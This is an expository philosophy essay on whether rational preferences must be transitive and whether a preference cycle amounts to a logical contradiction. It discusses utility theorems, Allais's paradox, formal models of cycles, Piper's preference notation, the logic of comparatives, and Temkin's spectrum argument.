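# Must rational preferences be transitive, and is a preference cycle a logical inconsistency?

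## What are transitive preferences, and what is a consistent formal system?

A preference cycle is a chain of preferences that leads back to its start, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists, who study how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices, have mostly treated such a person as irrational, and they often call the preferences "inconsistent". Logicians call a set of sentences inconsistent when a contradiction follows from it. Whether the two uses of the word amount to the same thing depends on some exact definitions.

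Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B because the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in title. None of these preferences looks silly on its own.

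### The structure of preferences

Decision theorists usually define preference relations in terms of a single one, that of ranking one option at least as high as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard definitions. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. If it ranks neither at least as high as the other, philosophers call this a preferential gap.

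An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options X and Y, it ranks X at least as high as Y, Y at least as high as X, or both. They are transitive if, whenever it ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z. They are acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to the option it started from.

The academic's preferences are complete, since she has a view on every pair, but they are neither acyclic nor transitive. She ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so transitivity requires her to rank A at least as high as C. But she strictly prefers C to A, which means she does not rank A at least as high as C.

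Transitivity can also fail without any cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells an old example with a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the last. Take three cups from the row, spaced so that a drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbours but can easily taste the difference between the two ends. The drinker is indifferent between the plain cup and the middle one, and between the middle one and the sweet one, yet strictly prefers the plain cup to the sweet one. Transitivity rules this out. But there is only one strict preference in the whole pattern, and one strict preference among three different cups cannot form a cycle. Acyclicity is therefore the weaker condition. (Suzumura consistency, a condition of intermediate strength, also rules the coffee drinker out.)

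The same entry illustrates a failure of completeness with a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. Suppose she can save one of them. Let A be saving the pyramids, B saving the panda, and A-minus saving the pyramids with one block badly cracked. A-minus is what Gustafsson calls a souring of A, because it is worse in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. She strictly prefers A to A-minus. She has no preference between A and B, and quite possibly none between A-minus and B either, because one cracked block is too small a difference to decide the choice.

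If her preferences are transitive, that last detail shows that she has a gap between A and B and is not indifferent. If she were indifferent, she would rank B level with A, and since she ranks A above A-minus, transitivity would put B above A-minus. A gap, unlike indifference, can remain when one option is made slightly worse.

Whether completeness is a fair demand depends on what a preference is. On the theory of revealed preference, which is popular among economists, preferences merely record choices or dispositions to choose, so an agent who has to pick something satisfies completeness automatically. Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. Because a person can choose without having reached a judgment, many of these philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists nonetheless follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey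 in requiring something weaker, that it be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

### Why a cycle has no utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each option. It represents an agent's preferences if the numbers match the rankings exactly, so that u(X) is at least as great as u(Y) just when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. For the academic's three contracts such a function would need

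u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which would make u(A) greater than itself. No number is. The argument does not even need the exact match. Ask only that a strictly preferred option get the higher number, and the same impossible chain appears.

The other two patterns also lack an exact representation. Because the coffee drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, every cup would need the same number, but the drinker strictly prefers one end cup to the other. A gap cannot be represented because, of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other. The coffee case can still be represented more loosely, with the drinker preferring one cup to another only when the difference in utility exceeds some threshold of perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a finite set of options has a representation of this general kind, with a threshold that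 may vary from pair to pair, if and only if the preferences are acyclic. Cyclic preferences therefore have no representation of this kind either.

On a finite set of options, some utility function matches the preferences exactly if and only if they are complete and transitive. The cases above show that an exact match requires both properties. Together they are also sufficient, because we can construct a utility function by giving each option one point for every option, itself included, that it beats or ties with. If the preferences are complete and transitive, these points rank the options in order of preference.

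### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utilities of this sort represent only the order of preferences, so it makes no sense to average them. Suppose one lottery has two equally likely prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has two equally likely prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If we replace the 5 with 10, the order of the four prizes stays the same, so the new numbers represent it just as well. But the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second lottery has the higher average.

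In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found out what more it takes. Their theorem concerns preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes (a lottery ticket, in effect), and it uses four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
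- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any prospect Z and any p above zero. Indifference carries over in the same way.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

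For a finite set of outcomes, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o).

p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under prospect X, and the sums run over all outcomes. Each side is an expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility theory is the theory that an agent's preferences over prospects have this form. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the axioms and verified the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

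The function is unique once we fix a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. The numbers now measure how far apart the options are as well as their order.

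An agent can break these axioms without having anything like a cycle. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, the agent first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. In a second choice, between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people take the shot at $2,500. If expected utility represented the first preference, then, after subtracting 0.66·u($2,400) from both sides, we would have

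0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0).

After a similar subtraction of 0.66·u($0), the second preference requires the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both preferences. Together they violate independence, since the two choices differ only in what happens in the 66% of cases where both options yield the same prize. A person with these preferences might still rank all four lotteries in order from best to worst.

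The theorem states an equivalence, which does not imply that preferences ought to be transitive. Similarly, a triangle has a right angle if and only if the squares on its two shorter sides add up to the square on the longest, but it does not follow that triangles ought to have right angles. Someone who learns that her preferences violate transitivity can infer that no utility function represents them, but she may not want one. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems of this type cannot justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility. That seems right for the mathematics alone. Justifying the rule requires a further premise about rationality, and the best-known attempt uses the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

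### Formal systems and contradiction

In logic, consistency is a property of sets of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the standard definitions. A formal system has a language, with a fixed alphabet and exact rules of grammar, and rules for inferring one sentence from others. A derivation is a finite series of such inferences from given premises to a conclusion. A contradiction is a sentence together with its negation. A set of sentences is formally consistent if no derivation from it leads to a contradiction.

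Here is a tiny theory, with English standing in for the symbols:

1. Every ferry is late.
2. The Aurora is a ferry.
3. The Aurora is not late.

Sentence 1 implies that if the Aurora is a ferry, it is late. Together with sentence 2, this implies that the Aurora is late. Sentence 3 is the negation of that conclusion, so the theory is inconsistent.

Any two of the three sentences are consistent. Failing to find a contradiction proves little, since the next derivation might produce one. Consistency can be proved by giving a model, which is a structure in which every sentence of the set is true. A structure is a collection of objects together with a choice of which objects the names and predicates stand for, and the objects need not be boats. For sentences 1 and 2, let the objects be the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and let "ferry" mean odd number, "late" mean prime number, and "the Aurora" mean 7. Both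 sentences are then true, because every odd number in the collection is prime and 7 is an odd number. The rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, and a sentence and its negation are never both true in one structure, so this one model shows that no derivation from sentences 1 and 2 can reach a contradiction.

The converse also holds, though it is much harder to prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1930 that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over objects. Logicians call Gödel's result the completeness theorem, but it is unrelated to completeness of preferences. A first-order theory is therefore consistent exactly when it has a model. It need not be true of the real world, so sentences 1 and 2 are consistent even if every real ferry is on time.

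In classical logic an inconsistent theory is useless because every sentence follows from it. For example, we can use the full ferry theory to prove that the moon is made of cheese. We start by supposing that the moon is not made of cheese. We can still derive from the theory that the Aurora is late and that it is not late. A standard rule lets us reject any supposition under which we have derived a contradiction, even if the supposition played no part in deriving it. So it is not the case that the moon is not made of cheese, and cancelling the double negation gives us that the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other sentence, including that the moon is not made of cheese. A consistent theory always leaves some sentence unproved.

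This result, called explosion, is a theorem of classical logic. Some logicians find it hard to accept because the conclusion may have nothing to do with the premises, and they have built paraconsistent logics in which it fails. A small minority, the dialetheists, hold that some contradictions are true.

Writers on decision theory borrow the word "consistency" from logic. Li describes transitivity as a matter of "consistency in preferences", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory says that Allais's pair of choices seems to involve an inconsistency. "Coherence" is a more neutral word for conformity to the axioms, and the academic with the three contracts is incoherent by that standard. Calling her preferences inconsistent in the logician's sense makes a further claim, that one can derive some sentence and its negation from "she prefers A to B", "she prefers B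 to C" and "she prefers C to A".

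## Is a preference cycle a logical contradiction?

As with the ferry sentences, we can test whether the academic's three preferences are inconsistent in the logician's sense by looking for a model of the sentences that report them. Write A ≻ B for "she strictly prefers A to B" and A ≽ B for "she ranks A at least as high as B". The sentences to test are

A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A.

### A model of the cycle

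The sentences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A are all true if A stands for rock, B for scissors and C for paper, and ≻ means "beats". Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The game is therefore a model of the three sentences, so they don't entail a contradiction.

The same game satisfies two of the usual conditions on preferences, completeness and asymmetry. Let X ≽ Y mean that X beats Y or is the same gesture as Y. This relation is complete because, for any gestures X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Beating corresponds to strict preference, and it is asymmetric because no two gestures beat each other. Only transitivity fails, since rock ≽ scissors and scissors ≽ paper, but not rock ≽ paper.

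Transitivity therefore does not follow from completeness and asymmetry. Its negation does not follow either, because all three conditions hold if we rank the gestures by the number of extended fingers (none for rock, two for scissors, five for paper). Logicians would call transitivity independent of the other two conditions. Euclid's parallel postulate is likewise independent of the rest of his geometry, so we can add it or deny it without contradicting ourselves.

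The model shows only that the cycle is formally consistent, and formal consistency does not depend on what "prefers" means. "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is married" are also formally consistent until we add that no bachelor is married. Perhaps the meaning of "prefers" supplies a similar premise that would make the cycle inconsistent.

### Adding transitivity

With transitivity and asymmetry as extra premises, a contradiction takes two steps:

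1. A ≻ B (cycle)
2. B ≻ C (cycle)
3. C ≻ A (cycle)
4. For any X, Y and Z, if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z (transitivity of strict preference)
5. For any X and Y, if X ≻ Y, then not Y ≻ X (asymmetry)
6. A ≻ C (from 1, 2 and 4)
7. Not C ≻ A (from 5 and 6)

Line 7 is the negation of line 3. Line 4 follows from transitivity as we defined it for ≽. Line 5 follows from the definition of strict preference, since someone who strictly prefers X to Y does not rank Y at least as high as X.

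The proof needs both premises, lines 4 and 5. Without line 4 (transitivity), the remaining lines are consistent, because rock-paper-scissors satisfies them when ≻ means "beats". They are also consistent if we keep line 4, drop line 5 and treat ≻ as an undefined relation. For example, if A, B and C are triplets and ≻ means "is the same age as", the relation is transitive and still forms a cycle. Hardly anyone disputes line 5, so the conflict is between the cycle and transitivity.

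*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, by the philosopher Adrian Piper, suggests why the cycle looks contradictory even without line 4. Transitivity resembles laws of logic such as the law that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. People therefore infer A ≻ C from A ≻ B and B ≻ C automatically. They notice that A ≻ C conflicts with C ≻ A but overlook the transitivity premise they used to derive it.

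Line 4 is also a factual claim about how the academic ranks things, and it is false. The statement that no car on a certain road goes faster than 50 contradicts the statement that a car on that road is doing 70. But a driver who does 70 where the limit is 50 has only broken the law, and a police report of the offence can be free of contradiction.

If we replaced line 4 with the norm that her preferences ought to be transitive, the proof would not reach line 6. We could not derive that she prefers A to C from the norm and lines 1 and 2, because people do not always have the preferences they ought to have. We could still derive that she violates the norm, but we would have to justify the norm itself. Sen (1993) similarly concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as objectives,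 values or norms.

### The comparison with contradictory beliefs

The best defense of calling a preference cycle "inconsistent" is that contradictory beliefs pass the same test. Suppose Sam believes both that the library is open today and that it is not. "Sam believes that the library is open" and "Sam believes that the library is not open" do not contradict each other, since both can be true of a muddled person. Yet everyone rightly calls Sam's beliefs inconsistent, because the two things Sam believes cannot both be true.

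Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023), in *Abstract rationality*, treat an attitude as a content together with a type, such as belief, desire or intention. In Sam's case, the contents of the beliefs contradict each other, but it is consistent to say that Sam holds them. Sam also breaks the norm against holding contradictory beliefs. This norm is a good one because beliefs are supposed to be true, and the contradiction means that one of Sam's is false whatever the library's hours are.

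The description of the academic is consistent, and she may be breaking a norm, but it is harder to find a contradiction in the contents of her preferences. In Dietrich and colleagues' scheme, the content of a preference is a pair, here two contracts, and a pair is neither true nor false. She cannot hold two of the contracts at once, but the same is true of a colleague who ranks all three without a cycle, so this does not make her preferences contradictory.

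Perhaps preferring A to B means judging that A is better than B. If so, her three judgments are each true or false, and they cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive. Some philosophers hold that it is transitive by its meaning. If they are right, her preferences would involve a contradiction like Sam's, but the argument would depend on a claim about betterness that the three sentences do not contain.

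Another possible test of inconsistency is whether the attitudes can be satisfied together. Someone who wants it to rain this afternoon and also wants it to stay dry cannot get both. The academic can act on each of her preferences when she is offered two contracts at a time, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. She runs into trouble only when all three are on offer, because whichever she takes, she prefers another. This is a real difficulty for her, but it makes her irrational only if we add a rule against taking an option when a preferred one is available. That rule is about choosing well, whereas Sam's contradiction exists before Sam does anything.

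Dietrich and colleagues call a set of attitudes of any type consistent if one could make it rational by adding attitudes and removing none. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and has no view about A and C, violates transitivity, but her preferences are consistent because she need only add a preference for A over C. If rationality forbids cycles, the academic's preferences are inconsistent, because no added attitude would remove her cycle.

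This kind of consistency is always relative to a theory of rationality. Under a theory that required only transitivity, the academic would count as consistent, because she could satisfy it by adding preferences until she preferred every contract to every contract, including itself, much as each triplet is the same age as all three. A theory that includes acyclicity makes her inconsistent, but it does so by directly forbidding her combination of preferences.

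### Savage's discomfort

In 1954 the mathematician Leonard Savage wrote that when someone points out that three of his preferences form a cycle, he feels uncomfortable in much the same way as when someone points out a contradiction in his beliefs. He said he never finds it hard to reverse one of the three. When he looks at them side by side, he finds that at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

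In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward cites this remark alongside what he calls the inconsistency argument. Its premises are that cyclic preferences would be inconsistent, and that if they would be inconsistent, they would be irrational. The argument works only if "inconsistent" means the same thing in both premises. If it means that the description of the person is contradictory, the rock-paper-scissors model shows that the first premise is false. If it means that the person violates the axioms of decision theory, the first premise is true, but the second assumes that violating those axioms is irrational, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

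Savage's remark does not settle whether a preference cycle is a logical contradiction, and he did not present it as a proof. He was replying to an imagined critic who seldom makes mistakes in logic but whose tastes violate the axioms, and he conceded that he did not see how to refute this critic. The remark is good evidence that Savage himself accepted transitivity as a norm. Someone who thought over a preference cycle among three job offers and still felt no discomfort would be evidence that not everyone accepts it.

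### Piper's notation for preferences

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper (2013) holds that a preference cycle really is a logical contradiction and doesn't just feel like one. On this account, the only workable concept of inconsistency is the one in classical logic, the violation of the law of noncontradiction, and decision theorists have failed to show that a cycle violates this law because their notation conceals the violation. In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, a reply to Gustafsson, Piper (2014) argues that cyclic choice has to unfold over time and complains that decision theory still has no settled formal meaning for "consistency".

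Decision theorists use transitivity to derive A ≻ C and C ≻ A from a preference cycle, and they call this pair inconsistent. But sentence logic replaces each whole sentence with a single letter, so the pair becomes "P and Q", which is no more contradictory than "it is raining and it is Tuesday". The standard remedy is to adopt transitivity and asymmetry as axioms for an ideally rational agent. Piper objects that this excludes cycles only from the theory, since some people do choose in cycles. A contradiction such as "it is raining and it is not raining" can't be true whatever axioms anyone adopts, and Piper wants the ban on cycles to have that kind of authority.

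Robert Paul Wolff, another philosopher, suggested to Piper that an ordinary proof would do. It is close to the seven-line proof above, with each strict preference spelled out in terms of ≽. Piper answers by putting letters for the sentences:

- P for A ≽ B, and Q for B ≽ A
- R for B ≽ C, and T for C ≽ B
- S for A ≽ C, and U for C ≽ A

Transitivity, applied to the three options, becomes "if P and not Q, and R and not T, then S and not U". The cycle becomes "P and not Q, and R and not T, and U and not S". Together they yield "S and not S, and U and not U". Piper grants that this validly derives a contradiction, but denies that it derives one from the cycle and transitivity. The letters no longer express either of those, since nothing about P and R shows that both concern option B.

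The observation about the letters is correct, but it doesn't undermine Wolff's proof. Replacing sentences with letters discards information, which can make a valid argument look invalid but can't make an invalid one look valid. If a contradiction follows from the logical form, it follows from any sentences with that form, including the ones about A, B and C. We could also use first-order logic instead of bare letters, since it represents the options and the relation between them.

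Piper also objects that ≽ expresses an attitude, though it looks like mathematics, and that ordinary logic does not apply freely inside attitudes. Lois Lane may prefer Superman to Clark Kent, though they are the same man, so we cannot always swap one name for another name of the same person when reporting what someone prefers. But Wolff's proof combines whole sentences of the form "she ranks A at least as high as B" without swapping any names, and Piper's own system permits this.

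In that system, a strict preference for A over B is written

P(A · ~B),

which says that the chooser selects A and rejects B. (The P now stands for "prefers", and Piper adds a subscript for the chooser.) The dot means "and", and the tilde means "not". What is unusual is that they join options, where in standard logic they would join sentences. Indifference, for which Piper uses "or", is P(A ∨ B): either will do.

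The usual rules of logic apply inside a single pair of brackets. Piper gives the example of Victor, who prefers "beans or veggies" to "beans or rice", written P[(beans ∨ veggies) · ~(beans ∨ rice)]. Rejecting "beans or rice" means rejecting both beans and rice, which leaves only veggies from "beans or veggies". Piper concludes that Victor really prefers veggies.

Piper's No-Trespass Rule forbids such reasoning between one pair of brackets and another. She needs the rule because, without it, even an ordinary, acyclic ranking of three options would count as a contradiction. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has the preferences P(A · ~B) and P(B · ~C), and pooling the contents of the brackets would give both ~B and B.

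Piper does not always keep to the rule. The same chapter uses truth tables to argue that transitivity and acyclicity are logically equivalent. The tables give B the same truth value in both pairs of brackets, so the supposition that someone prefers A to B and B to C comes out false in every row. Both conditions then hold trivially, as would any other condition that began with that supposition. The two are not equivalent, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, has preferences that are acyclic but not transitive.

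### Does the new derivation assume transitivity?

Piper's proof that a cycle is contradictory runs as follows, with A, B and C for her variables:

1. If P(A · ~B) and P(B · ~C), then P(A · ~C) (premise: transitivity)
2. P(A · ~B) and P(B · ~C) and P(C · ~A) (premise: the cycle)
3. P(A · ~C) (from 1 and 2)
4. If P(A · ~C), then not P(C · ~A) (premise: asymmetry)
5. Not P(C · ~A) (from 3 and 4)

Line 5 contradicts the last part of line 2. A variant uses the example of Rex, who prefers A to B, then B to C, and then, having forgotten his earlier rankings, C to A. From the second and third preferences, transitivity yields P(B · ~A). Combined with the first, it yields

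P(A · ~A).

Rex selects A and rejects A. The notation was designed to produce this formula, which does look more like a contradiction than anything in the standard symbols. Piper says it violates irreflexivity, the condition that nobody prefers an option to itself.

So the derivation explicitly assumes transitivity. Without that premise, the No-Trespass Rule blocks every other way of deriving a contradiction from the three preferences. Rock-paper-scissors again satisfies the remaining premises, with P(A · ~B) read as "A beats B", since no gesture beats itself and no two beat each other. The notation changes how the contradiction is written, but the premises are those of the standard proof.

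Piper claims that transitivity is a conceptual truth about what she calls a genuine preference. She denies that it is a tautology, and says it would be bad if it were, because cycles would then be impossible and people do sometimes produce them. She could therefore accept that transitivity is a premise. She lists it among five criteria for a genuine preference, along with asymmetry, irreflexivity, a form of completeness, and a condition that the options form a ranking with a lowest member. On her account, a person who chooses in a cycle is not expressing genuine preferences at all, and this is how she reads Savage's remark that one of his three preferences was no longer a preference.

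Even if genuine preferences are transitive by definition, it does not follow that the academic has contradicted herself. It is contradictory to call a married man a bachelor, but the mistake is the speaker's, and the man has done nothing illogical by marrying. In the same way, it would be contradictory for us to say that the academic has a cycle of genuine preferences. She would have some other attitude to the three contracts, and we would still need a reason to think that she would be better off with genuine preferences.

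Piper also tries to connect transitivity with a more general requirement, vertical consistency, that nobody could reject: if a thing is an F, and all Fs are Gs, then it is a G. Applied to preferences, this means that if everyone's preferences are transitive, then anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. That is true, but it has transitivity as a condition. The academic's preferences are not transitive, so the condition is false, and she satisfies the requirement without changing her mind.

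Piper's remaining argument is about memory and concepts. Piper argues that a conscious chooser must be able to apply the concept of one thing ranking above another in the same way over time, and must remember how the two options now in front of her compare with the third. Someone who does both, according to Piper, will see that by ranking A over B and B over C she has already ranked A over C. This argument fits Rex, who forgets. The academic, however, remembers all three of her preferences and can give her reason for each. Whether remembering the first two commits her to preferring A to C depends on what sort of relation preference is. If she remembers that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cath, she is committed to Ann being taller than Cath. But a football fan can remember that Leeds beat Hull and Hull beat Derby without being committed to any claim about Leeds and Derby.

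## Is transitivity part of what "better" and "prefer" mean?

English speakers know from the meanings of the words that "taller than" is transitive and "beat" is not. If "prefers" is also transitive by its meaning, the academic's preference cycle is a contradiction after all, like a married bachelor. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether "better than" is transitive by its meaning, and it seems to resemble "taller than" more closely than "prefers" does.

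### The logic of comparatives

The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic. "Better" is the comparative of "good", and Broome thinks that all comparatives are transitive, so that for any adjective F, if x is more F than y and y is more F than z, then x is more F than z. If he is right, nothing we learn about value could reveal a cycle of betterness, just as measuring basketball players could never reveal a cycle in which each is taller than the next.

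Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend the same schema as part of a general logic of comparatives, using evidence from how people talk. Suppose someone says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. This sounds about as bad as saying that the soup both is and isn't better than the salad. They also use an example from Samuel Wheeler. If someone invents the word "glof" and says, truly, that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

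Apparent counterexamples are easy to find. Suppose that Jupiter, Mars and Venus take turns in the sky as follows:

- Night 1: Jupiter is brighter than Mars, and Mars is brighter than Venus.
- Night 2: Mars is brighter than Venus, and Venus is brighter than Jupiter.
- Night 3: Venus is brighter than Jupiter, and Jupiter is brighter than Mars.

Suppose that Jupiter is brighter than Mars on most nights, Mars is brighter than Venus on most nights, and Venus is brighter than Jupiter on most nights. If we drop "on most nights" from these sentences, "brighter" seems not to be transitive. Dorr and colleagues reply that the shortened sentences still contain a hidden "on most nights", so "brighter" is not a plain comparative in them.

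Besides transitivity, they have another test of whether a comparative is genuine: if x is F, and y is at least as F as x, then y is F. Without it, this reply would be too easy. The phrase "more interested in some subject" fails both tests. Hilary can be more interested in some subject (mathematics) than Logan, and Logan more interested in some subject (physics) than Hilary, but Hilary is not more interested in any subject than herself, so the phrase isn't transitive. It fails the other test because Hilary may be interested in mathematics while Logan is interested in nothing and merely finds physics less dull than Hilary does.

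If Dorr and colleagues are right, the rock-paper-scissors model doesn't show that a cycle of "better than" is consistent. A model may reinterpret names and predicates, but it must keep the meanings of logical words such as "every" and "not" fixed, and "more" would be one of those words. A cycle of betterness would then be inconsistent without any added premise.

This would not mean that people who believe in such cycles misunderstand the word "better". When Dorr and colleagues call transitivity valid, they mean that its instances are necessarily true so long as we interpret the words uniformly, not that everyone who understands it must accept it. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued against transitivity, and they seem to Dorr and colleagues to understand perfectly well what they are saying. A dispute about logic can be substantive, as the dispute with the dialetheists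 is. Dorr and colleagues do not examine Rachels's and Temkin's cases, because they find transitivity's apparent validity far more compelling.

Most criticism of Dorr and colleagues concerns a different principle, the counterpart of completeness: if two things are both F to some degree, then one is at least as F as the other. People do say of two comedians, George Carlin and Richard Pryor, that neither is funnier and that they aren't equally funny. Dorr and colleagues attribute this to vagueness. *The Case for Incomparability* replies that vagueness doesn't behave this way. Nobody is on the borderline between short and medium height and also on the borderline between medium and tall, but Pryor would have to be on the borderline between less funny than Carlin and equally funny, and also on the borderline between equally funny and funnier. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value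 incomparability*, resist another of Dorr and colleagues' arguments, which assumes that anything good is better than anything that is not good.

These objections don't challenge transitivity, and some well-known arguments against completeness even rely on it. But they weaken the case for transitivity a little, because Dorr and colleagues defend both principles by pointing to inferences that sound valid. If such inferences are unreliable for completeness, they might also be unreliable for transitivity.

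### Degrees of goodness

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that "better than" is transitive by its meaning. On his account, "x is better than y" means that x has a higher degree of goodness than y. He adds that a thing's degree of goodness belongs to the thing itself, so it stays the same whatever we compare the thing with. Therefore, if x's degree is higher than y's, and y's is higher than z's, then x's is higher than z's.

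Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, points out that this needs a further assumption, that goodness lies on a single scale. Suppose Alan, Betty and Chico must all have the same fruit, and the value of each outcome is a triple of numbers for how good it is for Alan, Betty and Chico, in that order:

- Apples: (10, 0, 1)
- Bananas: (5, 2, 0)
- Cherries: (0, 1, 2)

These values stay the same whichever outcomes we compare. But suppose one outcome is better than another when it is better for most of the three people. Then apples are better than bananas (for Alan and Chico), bananas are better than cherries (for Alan and Betty), and cherries are better than apples (for Betty and Chico). If we added up the values instead, the totals would be 11, 7 and 3, and there would be no cycle.

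Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule as a theory of value. It would still put cherries above apples if Alan's love of apples were a million times stronger. Muñoz leaves open whether a more plausible rule could also produce cycles. Huemer could answer that a triple of numbers is not a degree, because degrees of anything run from lower to higher. This is a natural view of degrees, but it makes transitivity part of what "degree" means, so someone who doubts that betterness is transitive can equally doubt that goodness comes in degrees.

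### A spectrum of pains

The best-known case against transitivity is the spectrum argument, which Rachels devised in 1993. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, introduces it with two questions. The first is whether it is better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. By Temkin's estimate, over 95% of the thousands of people who have heard this question say the shorter pain is better. The second is about a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month. Is it better to add two years of excruciating torture, which you will forget and which will have no lasting effects, or one more bite a month? Again over 95% choose the extra bite, however long the life is.

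To see how the answers conflict, suppose the torture has an intensity of 100 and the mosquito bite about 1. A series of pains starts with two years of torture, and each later pain is 10% milder than the one before and lasts twice as long.

| Life | Intensity | Duration | Intensity × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 years | 200 |
| 2 | 90 | 4 years | 360 |
| 3 | 81 | 8 years | 648 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 16 years | 1,166 |
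| … | … | … | … |
| 44 | 1.08 | 17.6 trillion years | 19 trillion |

The usual answer to the first question implies that life 1 is better than life 2, life 2 is better than life 3, and so on down to life 44. If betterness is transitive, life 1 is better than life 44. But the usual answer to the other question implies that life 44, which never contains anything worse than a mosquito bite, is much better than life 1. Together, the two answers form a cycle of 44 lives.

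The lifespans are absurd, but we can replace years with people. Kraut's review of *Rethinking the Good* retells a version about depression. It starts by comparing ten people at level eight, who are seriously depressed six days a week, with fifty people at level seven. If each group is five times as large as the last, there are 781,250 people at level one, which we can take to mean feeling pretty down once a month. Many people would say that each step makes things worse but that the last outcome is still better than the first. The steps can be made larger for anyone who doubts them. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, the pain lasts 100 times as long at each step.

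The argument looks like the old paradox in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair is not bald. Kraut thinks Temkin successfully answers the objection that the argument fails in the same way. Perhaps one hair can make the difference between bald and not bald, but that gives us no reason to think that, somewhere on the spectrum, a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long is better.

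The argument does not show which claim to give up. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity is false, but now says only that transitivity and the two answers cannot all be true, and that each is hard to give up. Huemer gives up the answer about the mosquito bites. He argues that our feelings of aversion don't grow in proportion to quantity, so trillions of years of itching hardly seem worse to us than thousands, and we underrate how bad they would be. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of well-being, also accept that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. Temkin replies that few people are willing to believe this.

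Huemer also has an argument against giving up transitivity. Suppose you must suffer either all the odd-numbered pains in the table or all the even-numbered ones. If we pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 43 with 44, the even-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the even-numbered set seems worse. But if we pair 1 with 44, 3 with 2, 5 with 4, and so on up to 43 with 42, the odd-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the odd-numbered set seems worse. Believers in the cycle can avoid this result by rejecting the principle that one set of pains is worse than another if each of its members is worse than its partner, but that principle is also very plausible.

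### Essentially comparative value

Temkin describes how betterness could fail to be transitive. On what he calls the internal aspects view, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, which is Huemer's second step. On the essentially comparative view, which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what we compare the outcome with. We more or less multiply intensity by duration when we compare life 1 with life 2, but the durations hardly count when we compare life 1 with life 44, because one pain ruins years of a life and the other barely affects it.

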